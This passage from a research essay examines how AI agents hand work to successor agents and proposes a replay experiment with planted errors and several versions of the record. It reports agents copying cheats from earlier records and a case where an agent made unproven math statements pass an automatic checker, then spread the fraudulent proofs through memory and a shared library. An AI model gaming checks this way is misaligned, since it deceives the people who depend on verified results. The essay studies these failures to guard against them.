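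Starting a new episode therefore removed most of the effect, which is good evidence for using bounded episodes when the next job is separate. On a watch, however, the successor continues the same job and a full log would contain the cheat, which is closer to the team experiments. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents still copied it.

Notes can also pass on a cheat if their writer thinks it is useful. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent that found a way to make unproven mathematical statements pass an automatic check. The agent saved the trick in its memory as a breakthrough for future runs. The system also added the fraudulent proofs to a shared library, where other agents found them while looking for good techniques.

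### More knowledge or more independence

The full record gives a successor more of what its predecessor knew, but may also pass on more of the predecessor's mistakes. Liu's agents, when given the full record, did as well as the agent that had played every game. In KC and Budathoki's study, successor agents also benefited from logs that included failed attempts. When the handover came just after the first agent had responded to a failed test, giving the successor some account of the first agent's work raised the share of tasks solved by up to 19.4 percentage points.

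Cheng and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, but the problems in their study contained everything needed to solve them, so a wrong draft added little useful information. A successor taking over a half-finished software repair needs its history, and has tests that can expose a bad idea. A successor taking over a watch also needs the history but often has no such test. The log may be the only evidence of an alarm at 3 a.m., and it may also contain the predecessor's mistaken explanation of that alarm.

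A short note can have both weaknesses if it includes the explanation but omits the readings that would contradict it. A developer could instead give the successor the readings first and the predecessor's conclusions only after it has formed its own, much like an air traffic controller's preview. The developer could also have one episode continue the work with the full log while a second, preferably using a different model, checks the current situation without the log. The second episode would miss any error that only the history reveals.

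### Replaying the same handover

Researchers could measure this trade-off by stopping an agent partway through a watch, saving its state and planting an error, such as a false entry stating that a contractor has repaired a sensor. They would then start many successors from that point, using several models and five versions of the record:

- the current state of the system, with no history;
- a short handover note;
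- the predecessor's observations;
- its observations, reasoning and plan;
- the full log, including the action it was about to take.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) proposes testing the effects of the observations, the plan and the pending action separately. It also suggests including a harmless pending action to see whether successors simply complete whatever their predecessor started.

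The predecessor should also continue from the saved point, to test whether a successor catches more errors than the agent already on watch. Runs without a planted error would show how often successors raise false alarms or introduce their own mistakes. Asking successors about true facts in the history would measure what each version of the record preserves. If there is a tradeoff between preserving facts and catching errors, successors given more of the record will answer more of these questions correctly but also accept the planted error more often.

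The researchers would need about 170 independent runs for each combination of model and record version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 55% in the share of errors caught. Three models and five versions of the record would require 2,550 runs, not many more than KC and Budathoki's 2,172. The researchers would have to spread these runs over many different handovers, because repeated runs of one handover show only how successors handle that case. They would need more runs if results from the same handover tended to agree.

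They should also take the errors from real agents' work where possible. Vaid's agents copied cheats in 48 of 84 cases when other agents had written them, but in only 11 of 84 when the experimenters had.

Researchers can run the same handover many times with an AI successor started from a saved state, and each time it will have had no practice. A human handover can't be replayed this way because the people involved remember the first attempt, as the operators in the Durban refinery experiment did.
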